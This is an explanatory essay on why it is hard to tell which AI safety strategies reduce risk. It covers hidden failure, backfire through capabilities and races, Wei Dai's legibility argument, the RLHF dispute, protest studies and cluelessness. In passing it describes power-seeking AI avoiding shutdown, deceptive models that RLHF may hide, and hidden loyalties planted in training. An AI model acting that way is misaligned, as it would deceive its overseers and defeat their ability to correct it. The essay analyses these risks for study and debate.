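# Why it is hard to know which AI safety strategies reduce risk, and what unknown gaps mean for priorities

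## The question and why ordinary feedback is missing

AI safety is the field that aims to prevent harm from artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns catastrophes such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. People who want to make an AI catastrophe less likely can do technical research, draft regulation, campaign, recruit others into the field, or help society withstand the damage. They have very little direct evidence about which of these approaches reduce the risk, by how much, and whether any of them increase it. They also cannot be sure that anyone has identified all the dangers that matter.

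Experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis with contributions from over 100 experts, treats "loss of control" as a risk of uncertain likelihood and potentially extreme severity. The report uses the term for AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Some researchers find it plausible that this could lead to human extinction. Others think that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

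Much of the worry about AI concerns misuse or misalignment. Misuse is when people deliberately use AI to cause harm, for example to help them build a biological weapon. Misalignment is a system's tendency to behave in ways that conflict with what its developers or users intended. It can arise by accident in training. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

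*Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, a problem profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, sets out an argument for how AI could cause a catastrophe. It argues that companies will probably build very capable systems that pursue long-term goals. These systems may seek power, because almost any long-term goal is easier to reach if a system has more resources and isn't switched off. Capable enough systems could then disempower humanity, and people may build them without adequate safeguards because the commercial rewards are so large. Sceptics reject one or more of these steps, for instance by arguing that advanced AI will remain a tool without goals of its own.

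### Strategies and the words for comparing them

A *strategy* is a line of work that aims to lower the chance of an AI catastrophe. Technical strategies include alignment research, which tries to make systems behave as intended, and interpretability, which examines a model's internal workings to explain its behavior. Governance covers the rules companies set for themselves and the laws governments impose on them. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most capable models, according to Bengio and colleagues. Resilience work prepares for the failure of some safeguards by strengthening critical infrastructure and the institutions that would respond. Advocates try to persuade the public and politicians. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* defines field-building as developing talent and creating infrastructure for everyone else's work.

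The *portfolio* is the set of strategies people are pursuing, with the money and staff behind each. Anyone deciding where to add to it needs to know each strategy's *marginal value*, which is how much the next unit of money or work would reduce risk. This may differ a lot from the average reduction per unit so far.

Each strategy rests on a *theory of change*, the chain of steps by which it is supposed to reduce risk. For interpretability, the chain might have four steps: researchers learn to recognise deception inside a model, developers apply the method to their strongest systems, they find a dangerous one, and they fix or withhold it. Every step has to succeed, so if each has a 0.7 probability of success, independently of the others, the whole chain succeeds with probability 0.24.

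The *sign* of a strategy is whether it lowers or raises risk overall. Work has *backfired* if it was meant to lower risk but raised it. A *known gap* is a problem that somebody has named but that gets little work. An *unknown gap* is an important problem or approach that nobody has named.

### A drug trial, a business and a safety project

Medical researchers can test whether a drug works by giving it to some patients and a placebo to others, at random, and counting the deaths in each group. If 10% of untreated patients die and the drug cuts this to 9%, a trial with about 13,500 patients in each group has an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

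Now suppose that the chance of an AI catastrophe is also 10%, and that a safety project cuts it to 9%. This would be an enormous achievement, but nobody could observe it, because there is only one world and no control group. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is 91% if the project works, 90% if it does nothing, and 89% if it backfires and raises the risk to 11%. Seeing no catastrophe should therefore raise the odds that the project worked, rather than did nothing, by only about 1% (0.91/0.90 ≈ 1.01). These numbers are invented, but any modest change in the probability of a single event gives much the same result. A catastrophe would be somewhat more informative, but *Two Skillsets You Need to Launch an Impactful AI Safety Project* (2026) points out that it would come too late for anyone to act on the information.

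Neither a business nor a safety project has a control group, but a business has sales. *Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk* (Brinkman et al., 2026) uses this comparison to argue that reducing AI risk is harder than making a profit, since the market gives a founder a signal that a safety project never gets. One reader objected that far more people compete to get rich, so good openings for profit are scarcer than good openings for impact. That may well be right, but it doesn't make the effects of safety work easier to measure. The same reader added that in business, feedback from reality weeds out the people who are bad at it.

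Ordinary feedback exists for some harms from AI. Bengio and colleagues count AI-generated media and cybersecurity among the areas with robust empirical evidence, but for risks from future capabilities, researchers rely on modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theory. Even for the safeguards that companies already use, evidence of real-world effectiveness is limited, partly because there is little incident reporting and monitoring. Academic research provides little of this evidence. Of the 2,182 AI safety papers from 2020 to 2025 that *Whose Safety?* (2026) classifies by type of evidence, 0.8% draw on deployed systems, about 1% study people, and 0.4% audit a system.

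This lack of feedback leaves policymakers with what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may lock in measures that are ineffective or harmful, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, AI may cause harm first.

Holden Karnofsky thinks the feedback problem has eased, at least for people doing the work. He co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, and later joined the AI company Anthropic. In his earlier Cold Takes essay, *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, he warned that it could be hard to know whether safety research had reduced the risk. By 2025, in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he was describing a field full of well-defined projects with measurable outcomes. For example, researchers can train a model to deceive and then test whether a detection method catches it.

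These two positions are compatible. A team can learn in a week that its detector works on the models it trained, but this measurable outcome is a *proxy*, or stand-in, for the risk. Whether the detector will make a catastrophe less likely depends on the rest of the theory of change, and the team has no more feedback on that than before.

### Hidden failure

Brinkman and colleagues call the result "hidden failure", meaning that a project fails to have a positive impact and the people running it do not notice. They trace failure to three causes. A team may work on a problem that has little influence on the risk of catastrophe. It may choose a solution that would not work even if carried out well, such as interpretability research that is technically novel but does not help. Or it may execute a sound idea poorly.

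To see why such failures stay hidden, they separate adoption from effectiveness. Adoption means that people use, cite, fund or attend the thing. Effectiveness means that the thing lowers the risk when people do so. *Two Skillsets*, from the same series of posts, puts the relation in a rough formula:

Impact = Adoption × Effectiveness

A team can usually tell whether its work is being adopted if it checks, and it can increase adoption by trial and error, as a start-up would. It gets no comparable feedback on effectiveness. Impact is adoption multiplied by effectiveness, so a widely adopted project with zero effectiveness has zero impact, and one with negative effectiveness does more harm the more people adopt it.

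Even the best adoption figures leave it unclear whether a strategy reduces risk. Interpretability is the largest topic in the *Whose Safety?* count, with 761 papers, or 34.9% of the total. Yet *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability work on the mechanisms inside models, describes the usefulness of this work for safety as still under debate. One open question is whether other methods could detect deception or dangerous capabilities just as well. Advocacy has the same problem. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) reports that ControlAI has briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year, and that 112 of them have supported its campaign for binding regulation. These numbers are impressive for a campaign, but they measure support, which must still lead to a law, and the law must then reduce risk.

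The scheme's first category, "wrong problem", has a weak point. Brinkman and colleagues illustrate it with a researcher who studies fairness when the core risk is misalignment. Anyone who applies that test must already know which risk is the core one, and this is a large part of what the field is unsure about. Hidden failure describes well how a project can go wrong unnoticed, but it is much less useful for telling which projects have done so.

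### Karnofsky on the odds of doing good

Brinkman and colleagues open their post by stating that Karnofsky sees a 49% chance that his actions are making things worse. They label this a paraphrase, and it is sharper than what he said.

In the 80,000 Hours interview from July 2025, the host Rob Wiblin asked whether people can now be reasonably confident that a well-defined safety project is a net benefit, say 60% likely to be positive and 40% likely to be neutral or harmful, or whether it is "a sort of 51/49 situation". Wiblin leaned towards 60/40 for interpretability, alignment and security work, judged by how things look in 20 to 50 years. Karnofsky granted that such odds become more reasonable as the scope shrinks. But for the goal that brings most people to AI, improving the whole long-run future, he said, "I tend to think it's worse than 51/49." He added that the more considerations one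 learns about, the closer the figure comes to 50% plus some tiny amount.

So Karnofsky put the odds of doing good barely above even. He was less exact about harm. He said that most things that touch policy have a chance of being negative that approaches 50%, and that most work in AI has some effect on policy. That is close to the 49% in the paraphrase, but he was talking about AI work in general, not his own actions. The 51/49 ratio does not imply a 49% chance of harm either, because in Wiblin's framing the 49 includes projects that make no difference, which Wiblin thought was by far the most likely outcome for almost all of this work. Karnofsky's estimate is a considered impression from someone with long experience of funding such projects. No data set supports it, for the reasons already given.

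Karnofsky's reason is that good work can go wrong in many ways. A promising alignment technique might draw people away from a better one, or give developers a false sense of security. The writer Wei Dai bases a general argument on a similar worry. Karnofsky still calls AI safety a great cause to work in, and he accepted Wiblin's suggestion that doubling all of the work at once would probably have better odds than 51/49, because noise shrinks as the sample grows.

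A simple model supports this. Suppose projects are equal in size, and each has an independent 51% chance of helping and a 49% chance of harming. Among 100 projects, the probability that more help than harm is about 54%. Among 10,000, it is about 98%. This increase depends on the projects being independent. If they all rely on the same mistaken assumption, adding more projects does not cancel out the mistake.

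### Size, sign and the list of problems

Three separate uncertainties run through all of this, and they call for different responses.

The most familiar unknown is the size of a project's impact. *Two Skillsets* suggests that impact follows something like a power law, with a small number of projects producing most of it. Professionals' estimates of size are rough and change over time. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving recalls leaving technical grantmaking because building the field's capacity seemed several times more impactful, perhaps ten times, but now finds the technical opportunities significantly better than in 2021. Someone who is wrong only about size wastes effort that could have done more good elsewhere.

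Mistaking a strategy that increases risk for one that reduces it is worse, because extra effort then adds to the danger. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a possible example. Developers have people rate a model's answers, then train the model to give answers that score well. This helped OpenAI make ChatGPT usable and safer. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, notes that researchers still debate the method's overall effect, because it may create an illusion of alignment that makes a deceptive model harder to spot.

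Doubt about sign also led Jesse Clifton to step down in January 2025 as executive director of the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on s-risks, or risks of suffering on a vast scale. In *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk*, Clifton explained that he had come to think "we are clueless about the sign" of work to reduce s-risks. Unlike Karnofsky, who puts the odds just above even, Clifton concluded that he could not say which way the effect pointed. His conclusion was narrower in that it concerned s-risk work, though he thought it plausible that the same holds for efforts to improve total welfare. The centre's other conceptual researchers came to a similar view, but the rest of the staff and the board did not.

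Size and sign interact. Let *q* be the chance that a project lowers the risk, *g* the average reduction when it does, and *h* the average increase when it does not. The expected reduction is

*q* × *g* − (1 − *q*) × *h*

If a project has a 60% chance of helping and a 40% chance of doing harm, its expected effect is positive unless the harm would be more than 1.5 times as large as the benefit. At 51/49, the threshold falls to 1.04. Harm only 5% larger than the benefit would then make the expected effect negative, and nobody can estimate either quantity to within 5%.

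The third uncertainty, about the list of problems, arises because the formula also assumes that whoever fills it in has thought of everything that matters. Bengio and colleagues warn that many risks from general-purpose AI may not yet be fully understood or observable. Even people who have studied the subject for years change their emphasis. Karnofsky told Wiblin that he and others had long treated the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, as the big security risk, but that he had lately been thinking more about sabotage, such as a hidden loyalty that an attacker plants in a model during training. If nobody has thought of a consideration, it has no probability or size to enter in the formula, yet it could change the sign of the total. Philosophers discuss this problem as "unawareness". Clifton's successors, Tristan Cook and Mia Taylor, wrote that they were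 "likely unaware of many important considerations", but decided that the centre's work on s-risks should continue.

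## Arguments that safety work can raise risk

Safety work can backfire in at least four ways. It can produce findings that make AI more capable, reassure leaders who then deploy sooner, slow only the careful developers, or attract more people to building AI. All four depend on how other people respond, so a project can go exactly as planned and still raise the risk.

### How work can backfire

Safety findings can make AI more capable. Suppose a researcher finds a way to make models follow instructions more reliably. Developers adopt it because a reliable model is a better product. Sales and investment rise, the developers spend the money on stronger models, and dangerous systems arrive before anyone knows how to control them. The harm is small if developers would soon have found the method themselves.

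Safety work can raise risk by reassuring the people who decide about deployment. If a safety team fixes the faults that leaders can see, the leaders may conclude that the system is safe enough and release it sooner, and the remaining faults may then cause harm. For example, suppose each release of a powerful model carries a 2% chance of catastrophe and a developer plans five releases, for a total risk of about 9.6%. If safety work halves the risk per release but the developer responds by making ten releases, the total is still about 9.6%.

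Economists have found a related effect in models of AI races. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises work by Fudenberg and Koh on two firms that choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. The firms can keep racing forever only if the risk is low, so safety work that reduced a high risk to a low one could start a race. Whether this would leave the firms in more danger depends on how much risk remains at the higher speed.

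Restraint can raise risk when it binds only careful developers. If one company pauses to add safeguards, or one country passes a strict law, rivals can carry on and take the lead. The most advanced systems then come from developers with weaker protections, and the careful company loses the money and influence it needed for its safety work.

Anthropic gave the risk of pausing alone as one reason for loosening its safety commitments. Under its earlier policy, it would stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain that the model would be safe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic (2026) announced a new version in February. The July update, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the result could be a world that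 is "less safe". The company adds that this situation has not yet arisen. It now commits to its stricter industry-wide recommendations only where it can be confident that competitors are following them too.

This reasoning is plausible, but Anthropic benefits commercially from it. Every other developer could reason the same way, and then nobody would pause. The problem was foreseeable, since a commenter in the LessWrong thread *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes an earlier warning that responsible developers might keep such commitments while irresponsible ones rush forward.

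In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development, and the researchers varied how much risk the participants themselves could face. Falling behind made participants more likely to choose the unsafe option. If company leaders behave similarly, a developer that pauses may abandon its caution once rivals overtake it. But if the leading developer paused, its rivals would be under somewhat less pressure.

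Michael Dickens, who reviewed AI policy and advocacy for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, believes the risk of slowing only the safer developers is avoidable, and sees it as a good reason to prefer global cooperation to national or local rules.

Finally, warnings about AI can encourage people to build it. When campaigners describe AI as powerful enough to end civilisation, some listeners are more impressed by the power than by the danger, and they found AI companies or invest in them. More developers then compete, and each has less time for safety. Dickens believes that much past advocacy on AI risk backfired in this way by stressing AI's importance. He considers the mistake predictable and avoidable, and thinks campaigners should say that AI is risky without promoting it as a big deal. That may be hard, since the usual argument for extinction risk starts from the claim that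 AI will become extremely powerful.

### Wei Dai's argument about legibility

Wei Dai developed the worry about reassurance into a general argument in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (November 2025). He calls a problem *legible* if company leaders and policymakers can easily see or understand it, and *illegible* if it is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, though he recognises that this is a spectrum. His examples of legible problems include models that help terrorists build biological weapons and models that express a desire to cause human extinction.

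The argument runs as follows:

1. Leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI system, or allow others to, while a legible problem appears unsolved.
2. Solving the legible problem removes their reason to wait, so they deploy very advanced AI sooner.
3. Illegible problems do not make leaders wait, so some may still be unsolved at that point.
4. Earlier deployment leaves less time to solve them.

Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative value for preventing an existential catastrophe, much like work on making AI more capable. Work on illegible problems doesn't have this drawback. He thinks making illegible problems legible is the most important task, because leaders would then wait for a solution. He ranks this above trying to solve illegible problems directly, since researchers are unlikely to both solve an obscure problem and get the solution into deployed systems.

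On this view, a project can go from reducing risk to raising it even if the researchers don't change what they do. Their work on an illegible problem is valuable until someone makes that problem legible to leaders. After that, if other illegible problems remain, further progress on the original one brings deployment forward. Dai advises people and organisations to watch for this shift and redirect their work when it happens.

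Dai applies similar reasoning to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which tries to persuade the public and policymakers that misaligned AI could take over. He thinks MIRI focuses too much on this one danger, because if somebody made a breakthrough in alignment, the public would see no reason to keep holding AI back, even though other serious problems remained.

The argument occurred to Dai as he tried to work out why he felt bad about the philosopher Joe Carlsmith joining Anthropic to work on alignment. Dai had repeatedly called for more philosophers in the field, but he realised that he specifically wanted them to work on illegible problems. One reader replied that a person could join Anthropic to make such problems legible to its employees, and Dai agreed.

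Many readers asked for examples of illegible problems. Dai had left them out because he expected most people to misunderstand or dismiss them, but he later listed his own in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*. He also suggested there that it may be more effective to convince decision-makers that there are probably important problems they cannot see, so that they could be cautious without understanding each one.

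The argument depends heavily on the value of extra time. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai says that addressing some risks other than AI takeover probably requires a long pause, perhaps of several decades. For example, protecting the welfare of AI systems may require a good understanding of consciousness, which philosophers have long struggled to achieve. A commenter under the legibility post asked why most such questions could not wait until after people had built human-level AI, provided the AI let them correct it. If the questions can wait, extra time before deployment is worth much less. Dai replied that leaving moral questions open at that stage is dangerous.

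### Replies to Dai

Several readers doubted that leaders would hold back at all. One called the idea that they would "the halt assumption" and pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected leaders to give in to competitive pressure even if researchers clearly showed that a system had a 20% chance of catastrophic safety problems.

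Dai answered that his argument still works if "legible problems" is replaced by "problems that are actually likely to delay deployment". This keeps the argument valid but makes its conclusion much narrower, because a problem can be obvious to everyone without delaying deployment, and solving such a problem does not bring deployment forward. The change also weakens Dai's advice to make problems legible, since doing so is almost as good as solving them only if leaders respond by waiting.

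The examples of leaders going ahead are not conclusive either. One commenter pointed out that current releases are not very dangerous, so leaders might behave differently when more is at stake. Anthropic's policy change is better evidence for the doubters' view, because it concerns what the company would do if the danger became severe.

Another commenter called Dai's model "far too simplified" and gave Carlsmith as an example. Carlsmith was expected to work on Anthropic's model spec, a document that describes how its models should behave. The commenter thought Anthropic was extremely unlikely to slow development because of a poor spec, so without Carlsmith, dangerous AI would arrive just as soon and with a worse spec. The commenter also argued that problems often become easier to solve as they become legible, because researchers can demonstrate them in experiments and test solutions. On this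 view, the period just before AI becomes dangerous may be the most valuable time to work on them.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth was suspicious of arguments of this form, in which someone advises against a straightforward improvement because others will respond badly to it. He said the standard reply is "good things are good", and a more sophisticated one is to solve the part that is actually a problem. He added that he did not necessarily endorse either reply.

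Dai objected that the same heuristic would justify work on AI capabilities, since a safe and highly capable AI would also be good. Wentworth answered that capabilities research is different because it directly builds something dangerous. Dai replied that even a dangerous system does harm only if people deploy it too early or fail to secure it. He is right that both cases involve a human response, but that response may be much more likely in one case than in the other, so the two need not be equally harmful.

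Wentworth thinks that people who make progress on legible problems often make the illegible ones worse, and this worried him more than the effect Dai describes. Unlike Dai's argument, his does not require leaders to hold back, because the damage occurs even if the date of deployment stays the same.

Some readers questioned the idea that a project's value flips once its problem becomes legible. One argued that problems usually become legible gradually, and that working on a partly legible problem is a good way to make it more legible. Another noted that failed research on a legible problem can support caution. For instance, if attackers keep defeating every defence against misuse, policymakers have more reason to hold back.

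Dai was surprised that nobody seemed to have written down such a simple argument before. A commenter in the same thread traced the core of it to a 2023 talk by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who imagined a company about to deploy transformative AI and asked what research he could do now to improve its alignment plan. The commenter suggested that the real disagreement is about which problems leaders will recognise in time. If problems become obvious as AI improves, researchers should prepare solutions for when they do. Dai is much less optimistic that leaders will recognise the philosophical problems.

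### The dispute over human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or training on people's ratings, is the main historical case. Critics say it backfired by making AI more profitable and by hiding problems. Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, argued in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023) that this early work had significant value.

His main defence is that RLHF was a step towards harder problems. He had long expected the simple version to run into difficulties, because people find it hard to judge the consequences of an AI's actions, and a system could behave well until it had a chance to do serious damage. But before 2017, most researchers he talked to thought training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical for more mundane reasons, so they had little interest in what would go wrong later. Getting the basic method to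 work made it possible to study its failures.

Many of the more ambitious proposals also use the same components. In *debate*, for instance, AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge decide which answer is right, and developers still have to train the systems on those judgements. Christiano thinks that people who have implemented a simple method are better prepared to implement a complex one.

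Dai considers this defence in a footnote. He accepts that solving an illegible problem may first require solving legible ones, as when researchers must learn to align current models before they can align much more powerful ones. But he would ask Christiano whether some even less legible problems would be safer and more valuable to work on.

Christiano argued that RLHF mattered little to AI companies' revenue at the time and that training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He expects safety research to account for only a small part of progress in capabilities, because there are few safety researchers and they are not trying to speed AI up. He guessed that his work at OpenAI sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent while he was there and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

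Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, strongly disagreed. ChatGPT had just become a huge success, and he thought RLHF was almost the only difference between it and the earlier GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT's effect on AI capabilities was equivalent to about $10 billion of investment, partly because it set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft.

Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mostly because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily use, at a time when the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He thought people would have noticed soon anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. He also thought someone else would probably have developed RLHF, because the team behind ChatGPT specialised in reinforcement learning and would have built this or something equally good.

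If RLHF was coming anyway, Christiano's work did less harm and less good. His defence holds only if the early start helped safety more than it helped products. On the same question, Habryka recalled that people who defended the work had also told him it probably would not happen without them. Nobody can check what would have happened after 2017 without Christiano's team, so the two estimates remain informed guesses, and Christiano was judging his own work.

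The two sides also value delay differently. Christiano expects most of the effective safety work to happen when systems are much closer to being dangerous, because researchers can then study the failures directly. He also thinks that holding back RLHF would have led people to underestimate AI for longer and then invest more abruptly. On this view, a year of delay in 2020 was worth less than a year of delay just before dangerous systems arrive. Dai's argument is strongest for delays in that later period.

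Critics say RLHF hides problems because it may remove the faults that human raters notice and leave the others. Christiano accepts that RLHF produces models that avoid behaviour that looks bad, and that some bad behaviour looks fine. But he answers that researchers can still train models without RLHF when they want to see the original faults, and that RLHF makes it easier to create realistic examples of models misleading their overseers. He also believes that without RLHF, developers would have covered up the visible faults with cruder fixes. In 2025, RLHF was still Wentworth's central example of legible work making illegible problems worse.

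One commenter under Dai's post argued that fear of helping capabilities also does harm, because it scares people away from new, concrete ideas about alignment and has almost certainly slowed alignment research more than it has slowed AI. Another commenter had the opposite impression, but admitted that the question would be difficult to study objectively.

### A break-even example

An example with invented numbers clarifies these disagreements. Suppose solving a visible problem lowers the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points if leaders would have deployed the system without a solution. Let *q* be the probability that they would have.

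If leaders would instead have waited for a solution, the visible problem would never have caused harm, so solving it removes no risk. But it does bring deployment forward, say by two years. If the risk from unseen problems would have shrunk by 3 points in each of those years, the work costs 6 points. The expected reduction in risk is

10*q* − 6(1 − *q*) = 16*q* − 6

The work therefore helps only if *q* is greater than 6/16, or 0.375. On average, it removes 2 points of risk at *q* = 0.5 and adds 2.8 points at *q* = 0.2.

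The threshold moves a lot when the assumptions change:

| Assumption | The work helps only if *q* exceeds |
| --- | --- |
| The original example | 0.375 |
| Unseen problems shrink by 1 point a year instead of 3 | 0.17 |
| Deployment comes five years sooner instead of two | 0.60 |
| The work also makes unseen problems worse by 2 points, as Wentworth fears | 0.50 |
| The work also reduces unseen problems by 2 points, as Christiano hopes | 0.25 |

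The value of *q* also varies by problem. It is probably close to 1 for improvements to a model spec, because a poor spec would hardly delay anyone. It may be much lower for safeguards against biological weapons, which Dai counts among the problems that hold up deployment. His argument is therefore a reason to ask what each solution would allow companies to do, but only a weak reason to avoid legible problems in general.

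Even for biological weapons, it isn't obvious that work on safeguards reduces risk. After reading Dai's post, one commenter cared slightly less about protecting against severe AI-related chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. That change is justified only if companies would wait when they lacked safeguards. If they would go ahead anyway, less work on safeguards means more danger.

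### Does advocacy backfire?

More directly, campaigning for AI regulation might turn the public or politicians against it. Dickens takes this risk seriously but thinks people have to accept it at some point, because nobody can get policies passed without advocating for them. Waiting would make sense if later advocacy were less likely to backfire, but he finds that few critics argue this and more oppose advocacy unconditionally.

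He also points to evidence on protests, which he reviewed in *Do protests work?* He looked for natural experiments, in which chance determines who is exposed to a protest, and found five. Most use rain, which keeps people away from protests. Researchers can compare places that had unexpected rain on the day of a protest with places that stayed dry. If support for the cause is later higher in the dry places, the protests probably helped.

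*Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag, Veuger and colleagues, 2013) applied this method to the conservative Tea Party protests of April 2009. Rain on the protest day reduced the Republican vote share in a later election by about 1 percentage point. As a placebo test, the paper repeated the analysis with rain on other dates. None of the placebo dates from 1980 to 2008 produced a cumulative effect as large.

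The Democratic vote did not fall where the protests were larger, so Dickens infers that the protests brought out more supporters without changing many minds. *When do protests affect policy?* (2017), a post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, similarly suggests that protests mobilise activists, who then persuade others, and that this mechanism matters more than the study's exact figures.

A study of the first Earth Day, in 1970, also passed its placebo tests. Rain on that day predicted weaker support for environmental protection in later surveys, and more birth defects about ten years afterwards. Rain on other days did not. The other studies were less convincing:

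- For the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020, six of nine placebo periods gave statistically significant results. Rain a month before the protests appeared to matter almost as much as rain during them, so Dickens left the study out of his combined estimate.
- For the 2017 Women's March, rain did not predict how many people attended. The researchers had to use a more complicated mixture of weather conditions, which Dickens trusts less.
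- For the civil rights era, the natural experiment covered only violent protests, and these backfired.

Dickens is 90% confident that protests work in certain contexts. When he combined the results for three peaceful movements, the estimated chance of a negative effect was 0.2%. Adding the violent protests raised it to about 20%. He is rightly wary of such precise figures, given how few studies there are. He also discloses that he donated to PauseAI US, which organises protests, in 2024 and would prefer to find that protests work.

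This is decent evidence that peaceful protests do not usually reduce support for their cause. Dickens infers that milder advocacy, such as talking to policymakers, is even less likely to backfire, though he says he has no direct evidence for this. The studies measure votes, attitudes and, for Earth Day, effects on health. They do not test whether warnings about AI draw people into building it, or whether a successful campaign slows only the careful developers. A protest could win public support and still raise the risk in either way.

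Some people worry that weak laws will use up the political will for stronger ones. Dickens looked briefly at historical examples and found cases in both directions, but his impression was that weak regulation led to strong regulation more often than not. For example, early environmental laws were weak, and later laws strengthened them.

His main remaining concern is that some people he respects believe advocacy backfires by default. He does not understand why they believe this and accepts that he may be missing something important.

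## The argument that unforeseen consequences defeat comparison

The kinds of backfire described so far are ones people have already thought of, but a more general argument starts from consequences that nobody has foreseen. If this argument is sound, people who care about all the effects of their actions have no grounds for preferring any AI safety strategy to another, or to doing nothing.

### Cluelessness and unawareness

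Almost anything a person does has large effects that nobody can foresee. A driver who holds up traffic for a minute changes when some couples conceive, and so changes who lives for centuries afterwards. The driver has no reason to expect these effects to be good rather than bad, and can reasonably ignore them. In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves described a more troubling situation, which she called *complex cluelessness*. In this situation, we have some reasons to think that the unforeseeable effects of one action would tend to be much better than those of another and other reasons to think they would tend to be much worse, and it is unclear how to weigh these reasons.

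AI regulation seems to fit this description. A strict national law might give safety researchers more time, or it might let careless developers abroad take the lead, and each possibility has further effects that are even harder to trace.

Andreas Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* (2020) combines this problem with a decision rule. When the evidence is too weak to support a single probability for each outcome, a person can use a set of probability distributions that are all compatible with the evidence. Under the *maximality rule*, the person should prefer one option to another only if it has the higher expected value under every distribution in the set. Mogensen argues that this plausible rule is in tension with many priorities proposed by effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible. The indirect effects of any action matter enormously, and nobody can predict them well enough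 for one option to have the higher expected value under every distribution.

In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, Anthony DiGiovanni (2025) traces much of the difficulty to *unawareness*, meaning that people have not thought of some outcomes and have only a rough idea of others. He credits several key points to Jesse Clifton, who stopped leading the Center on Long-Term Risk because of similar doubts. Unawareness is different from cluelessness, which is being unable to compare one's options. Someone can accept that people overlook a great deal and still deny that this makes them clueless.

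### The three premises

DiGiovanni (2026) restated the argument as three premises in a June summary also titled *Cluelessness*. The argument concerns *impartial altruism*, which gives weight to everyone an action affects, however distant they are in space or time.

His normative premise is that preferring action A to action B on impartial grounds requires reason to expect that an idealised version of oneself, able to add up all the possible consequences, would give A the higher expected value. It is not enough for A to seem good or follow a sensible rule of thumb. Nobody has to do the sum, but they need some basis for a belief about its result.

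According to the conceptual premise, a person whose picture of the consequences is coarse enough has no basis for expecting their idealised self to rank A above B, below B or level with it, so the two actions are *incomparable*. The premise rules out both assigning each action a precise expected value anyway and insisting that there is always a best guess about which is better.

The empirical premise is that people's understanding of the consequences is this coarse for any two actions they might take. It follows that nobody can justify preferring one action to another on impartial grounds. DiGiovanni is less certain of this than the argument alone suggests. When a reader asked whether all humans are clueless all the time, he answered that they "probably" are at present, but that far more evidence and better theories might one day make some comparisons possible.

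Incomparable options differ from equally good ones. If two options are equally good, any small improvement to one makes it the better choice, but incomparable options can stay incomparable after such an improvement. For example, someone with no idea whether an AI pause would help or harm the long-run future will still not know whether a pause is better overall after learning that it would also save a little electricity.

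The argument depends mostly on its empirical premise, for which DiGiovanni gives two main reasons. First, the categories people use are too broad. "Misaligned AI takes over", for example, covers both a future in which the AI converts everything into paperclips and one in which it leaves humans 1% of the reachable universe. Second, the possibilities that no known category covers form a *catch-all*, and those that people discover are not a fair sample of it. People who are eager to act may think of reasons for acting, while those who fear blame may think of reasons against it. Personal interests, chance conversations and the habits of a small community also affect which ideas come up.

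His example is campaigning for the welfare of digital minds. Suppose a campaigner realises that public sympathy for AI systems could help misaligned ones take power. The campaigner should count this new risk. Whether they should also become more pessimistic about effects they haven't thought of depends on how likely they were to notice bad effects rather than good ones, and they have very little basis for judging that.

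In the 2026 summary, he also argues that people trying to improve the far future will probably discover more considerations that reverse their view of a strategy, because this has happened repeatedly before. One example is the suspicion that early warnings about AI drew people into building it.

### Unawareness-inclusive expected value

To compare strategies under these conditions, DiGiovanni defines an *unawareness-inclusive expected value*, or UEV. The first step is to break each broad category into more detailed sketches of how it might go, and to give each sketch a value. Because the evidence does not fix how likely the sketches are, the next step is to list every admissible way of weighting them. The UEV of a strategy *s* is the set of expected values that results:

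UEV(*s*) = { Σ *p*(*w* | *s*) × *v*(*w*), for every *p* in *P* }

Here *w* is a detailed sketch, *v*(*w*) is its value, *p*(*w* | *s*) is its weight if someone pursues strategy *s*, and *P* is the set of admissible weightings.

Suppose that, of the two sketches of an AI takeover, the paperclip future has a value of 0 and the future that leaves humans a share has a value of 10. One admissible weighting gives them weights of 0.8 and 0.2, so takeover has an expected value of 2. Another reverses the weights, which makes the expected value 8. If the evidence favours neither weighting, the answer is the pair 2 and 8, and choosing 5 because it lies in the middle would be arbitrary.

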